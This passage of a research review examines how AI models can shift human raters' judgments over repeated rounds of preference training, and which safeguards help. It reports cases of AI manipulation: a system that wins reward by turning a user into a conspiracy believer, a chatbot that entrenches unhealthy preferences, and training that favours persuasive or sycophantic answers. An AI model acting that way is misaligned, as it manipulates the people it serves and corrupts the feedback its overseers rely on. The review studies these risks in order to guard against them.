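Training could also produce a constant push that nobody asked for. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when developers treat people's preferences as fixed although the AI system can change them. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man who doesn't want to see them. He would rate the first one at −100, but it would turn him into a believer who would rate each later one at +100. Over more than two steps, the system earns the highest total by showing him conspiracy theories every time. A simpler version of this problem arises in labelling if raters see an answer together with the model's argument for it. A persuasive argument raises the rating, so training makes such arguments more common.

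A model may also keep influencing raters because their labels barely change it. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that in two standard preference datasets, the answers that raters preferred and rejected differed mostly in length, tone and style, and little in the values they expressed. Training on such data does little to change a model's values, which limits how much influence can pass from raters to the next model, but the model can still influence the raters. If it moves only a tenth of the way towards the average label each round, it stays far from their views for longer and keeps shifting them. In the loan example, the model and raters would eventually meet at 55 instead of 42.3. A project that deliberately collected labels on moral questions would probably change the model more.

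| What the arguments do each round | Raters' own opinion after ten rounds | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Favour the model's position, which then moves to the average label | 42.3 | 42.3 |
| Favour the model's position, which then moves a tenth of the way to the average label | 50.4 | 55 |
| Favour a position that stays at 80 | 54.0 | 80 |
| Push 12 points upwards | 56.8 | The end of the scale |

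All four rows assume that the same raters return each round and that the part of each shift they retain never fades further. Using new raters each round would stop the drift, because they haven't been shifted by earlier rounds. Their labels can still be biased. A constant push of 12 points would produce an average label of 52 in every round, but the average would no longer rise to 53.7 and then 55.4.

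Recruiting new raters helps only if the wider public hasn't shifted too. If millions of people use the same model, new raters may already have absorbed its opinion. The eight-week experiment with a hidden persuader suggests that ordinary use has had little effect of this kind so far, but the chatbot in that experiment didn't push everyone in the same direction.

### When does retraining settle?

The loan example is a special case of performative prediction, in which a model's predictions change the outcomes they are meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (2020) proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the model's influence on its data is small enough and the training objective meets certain mathematical conditions. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) applies this framework to repeated training on human feedback and concludes that such training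 is not guaranteed to converge steadily.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a simple version. The outcome is the sum of a stable signal, which doesn't depend on the model, and β times the model's last prediction. Hardt's example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video and shows promising videos more prominently. Suppose a video would earn 10 minutes on its quality alone and each predicted minute adds half a minute of viewing (β = 0.5). With repeated retraining, the prediction settles at 10 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 20 minutes. If each predicted minute adds a full minute (β = 1), the prediction grows by 10 minutes every round.

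So feedback can still inflate a stable result. The loan example with *r* = 0 avoids this because raters average their own opinion with the model's, using weights of 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to 1. Hardt also shows that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining settle even when feedback is strong. Retraining then recovers the direction of the stable signal, though not necessarily its size.

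### An AI trained on slightly biased people

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports the closest experiment to the full loop. The researchers showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the arrays were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers gave that response 65% of the time.

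Another 50 people then judged 300 arrays with this classifier as an adviser. They had practised alone first, and by the end of the practice they showed no bias towards "more sad". For each array they gave an answer, saw the classifier's answer and could then change their own. The share of their initial answers that were "more sad" rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. There was no such rise when the advice came from other people, who were less biased than the classifier.

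The classifier exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a 3-point lean toward "more sad" added, it reproduced the 3-point lean. When they trained it on random answers with the same lean, it answered "more sad" every time. If nothing else predicts the answer, a classifier matches the data best by always giving the slightly more common one.

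This undermines the loan example's assumption that the new model takes the average label as its position. Moral labels are often inconsistent, so a model trained on them might exaggerate a small lean. In the face experiment, a lean of 3 points from an even split grew to 15, about five times as large. If every round of training did that and raters moved 30% of the way towards the model, the feedback would be 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, above Hardt's limit of 1, and the lean would grow until nearly all the labels fell on one side. A constant fivefold exaggeration is unlikely, but the calculation shows that the lean could compound even if raters kept none of their shift between rounds.

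Language models don't necessarily amplify biases in their training data. Taori and Hashimoto, in *Data Feedback Loops*, found that the amount of amplification is closely linked to whether a model's outputs behave like samples from that data. A model that gives an answer 53% of the time because 53% of people did adds no bias. Training with a reward model pushes towards amplification. If 53% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the usual formula scores A only 0.12 higher, but a model trained hard enough for high scores will give A almost every time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a related case, in which a bias in the preference data carries over into the reward and makes the trained model agree with users too readily.

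In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked 100 people which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager. Participants chose a White man 32% of the time before seeing pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, and 38% of the time afterward. White men appeared in 85% of those pictures. A comparison group who saw abstract patterns did not show this increase.

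These experiments differ considerably from moral labelling. Judging faces seen for half a second involves no reasons, and the classifier offered none. The loop also ran only once, since nobody trained a second classifier on the newly biased answers. Glickman and Sharot did not test whether the bias lasted after the sessions. The study does establish that each link can carry a bias forward, and that the AI link can enlarge it.

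### Lock-in in simulations and chat logs

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied another way the loop could build, through growing confidence. In their mathematical model, many people and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity. The system learns from everyone's beliefs and reports back a combined estimate. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own earlier belief, so everyone counts the same evidence again each round.

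Qiu and colleagues proved that the group settles on a false belief if

(number of people) × (AI's trust in each person) × (each person's trust in the AI) > 1.

With 100 people, the limit is only a little more than 0.1 for each kind of trust, where 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Below the limit, new observations eventually correct the group. The result depends on people never realising that the AI's estimate contains their own. It also assumes that trust doesn't change with group size, though the researchers acknowledge that people tend to give each voice less weight in a large group.

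They also simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, each playing a person with an opinion from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority", played by the same model, that summarised everyone's opinions. On all four topics, the opinions converged near one extreme. This shows a possible mechanism, but copies of one model may converge more readily than a hundred different people would.

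Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in what users wrote. Variety fell over the year with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5. It also took a downward turn after all three model updates they could study, though not on every measure. When they followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for other influences, all six measures pointed downwards, but only two were statistically significant, and the main measure was not one of them.

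The researchers call this early evidence. People can write about a narrower range of topics and still disagree about them. A change after an update also doesn't show that the new version learned its opinions from users, because the update may have changed what people found the chatbot useful for.

A Google DeepMind simulation suggests that the loop could also hold opinions in place. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant that learns its user's past values and pulls the user back towards them while society changes. In the basic version with one user, the formula for how far the user's values lag behind society's implies that the default level of AI influence doubles the lag, and that five times that influence makes the lag six times what it would be without AI. The lag shrinks if the assistant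 updates its picture of the user faster. The study used no human data, and its assistants reflect the user's own past instead of arguing for a position.

### How well would the safeguards work?

Few studies have tested safeguards over repeated rounds of training. Most of the evidence comes from single sessions and inferences from the loan example.

Asking raters for a judgment before showing them the argument protects their label on that case, but not on later ones. Glickman and Sharot's participants always answered first, and their first answers still drifted by more than 10 percentage points. In another of their tasks, people estimated what share of moving dots was going to the right. An algorithm that overestimated the share by about 25 points shifted people's own first estimates by about 2 points within 30 trials. Developers could reduce this carryover by collecting all the unassisted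 labels in a project before showing anyone an argument.

Showing raters arguments on both sides would give the loop less to build on if the opposing arguments mostly cancel out. Cutting a constant push from 12 points to 3 would reduce the drift from 1.7 points a round to 0.4. Debate also helped people judge unfamiliar factual claims. But on commonsense questions, seeing both sides made people less sure of right answers, so balanced arguments could pull clear moral judgments towards the middle and train the next model to treat those questions as open. This safeguard suits questions on which unassisted raters already disagree. The order of the arguments should be random, in case people favour the last one they hear.

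A **truth constraint**, which tells a model to use only accurate claims, made a model much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, though it could still mislead by selecting facts. The constraint should help when a moral question depends on facts, such as how often borrowers fail to repay, but it does little when the raters already have the facts and the argument is about which of them matters most.

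**Matched length.** Giving both sides the same number of words keeps either from being more persuasive just because it says more. Political arguments were less persuasive when messages were shorter and slower, but shorter replies didn't detectably weaken the effect of conspiracy dialogues, so it is unclear how much length matters by itself. Matching length is easy and makes a comparison fairer, but it doesn't remove differences in the strength of the arguments.

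**Arguments from other models.** If a different model writes the arguments, the model in training can't reinforce its own opinion or earn a higher reward by persuading its raters. But an outside model whose position never changes would keep moving raters toward that position. In the loan example, returning raters would move 14 points in ten rounds if the outside model stayed at 80, compared with 2.3 points if the arguments came from the model in training. Several outside models would be better than one if their biases differed, but the accuracy gap shared by every model in the American election study suggests that they often may not.

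Having raters judge a case again after a delay would reduce the argument's influence but not eliminate it. If shifts in moral judgment fade as they did for Lyu and colleagues, a 12-point shift would still be 7 to 9 points after two weeks. At the rate seen for British political opinions, it would be about 5 points after a month. Some raters also won't return. A ten-month wait would remove most of the influence, but few developers would hold back their training data that long.

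The most informative safeguard is **a group of raters who never see model arguments**, because it shows what raters would have said without the model, as the unaided annotators did in the theme-labelling experiment. The developer should assign people to this group at random, give them the same facts and time as the other raters, and replace them regularly. Even then, the group can't detect a shift that has already reached the whole public.

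A developer without such a group might use the models themselves to estimate the feedback. Hardt shows that, under constant conditions, two consecutive rounds of retraining are enough to do this. In the loan example with *r* = 0, the model goes from 80 to 52 and then to 43.6. The second change is 0.3 times the first (8.4 ÷ 28), so *s* is 0.3. The raters' own opinion is (52 − 0.3 × 80) ÷ 0.7 = 40. In practice, companies change much else between models, and Hardt notes that the method fails if the feedback or the underlying signal varies over time.

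If a hundred raters read the same argument, their agreement isn't a hundred independent judgments. Huang, Liu and colleagues tested a similar problem with two small language models in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026). Each model read a piece of evidence followed by eight reports that only repeated it. After ordinary training on the task, the models' confidence drifted by about 1 unit of log-odds, enough to move a probability from 50% to 73%. Training them to recognise repeated evidence cut the drift by about 90%, and they still responded to new evidence. The puzzles were artificial and stated where each report came from. Labels would need a similar record of what each rater saw, which a developer can't reconstruct afterwards.

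A record is also more dependable than a warning to raters, since warnings about a biased writing assistant didn't stop it from shifting people's opinions. People may not notice the influence either. In the dots task, participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although both influenced them equally.

### Would excluding model arguments discard good reasons?

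A model's argument may help raters notice something they missed, such as a risk to a third person. If developers train only on labels that raters gave without a model's help, they lose that improvement along with any manipulation. Glickman and Sharot's results support this objection, since the average error in participants' own first estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points when they worked with an accurate algorithm. Carroll and colleagues add that a system built to satisfy people's initial preferences can trap them in those preferences. In their example, a therapy chatbot learns a user's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and keeps encouraging those patterns when he might otherwise have come to question them.

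A developer can keep one group of raters away from model arguments and still make use of the arguments. It can collect labels from raters who saw them and raters who didn't, then examine the cases where the labels differ. If an argument supplied a fact, someone can check the fact and give it to every rater without the model's conclusion. If it supplied a moral reason, one person can restate the reason in plain words and another can write the best reply. If the reason still persuades people after that, its effect depends less on the model's polish or the number of claims it made.

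Changing which views people see can also work better than hiding them. In the two large experiments of *Resampling reduces bias amplification* (2023), researchers adjusted which of other people's views participants saw, to better represent the wider population. Bias grew less, and people kept the benefits of sharing information. The participants learned from one another, not from a model, but a developer could apply the same idea by choosing arguments that represent the range of serious positions on a question, regardless of which ones a model produces most readily.

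Developers must still decide which label to train on when the assisted and unassisted ones disagree. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what an AI system should aim for when it can change people's preferences. They found that each either allowed influence people might not want or made the system so cautious that it would often do nothing. This counts against a fixed rule of always using the first answer or always using the last. A more workable policy is to use the unassisted label by default and adopt the assisted one if the reason behind it still persuades people after they read a reply, after time has passed, and when another author restates it. That policy would reject some good reasons, because people forget sound arguments as well as bad ones, and a short paraphrase may lose a subtle point.
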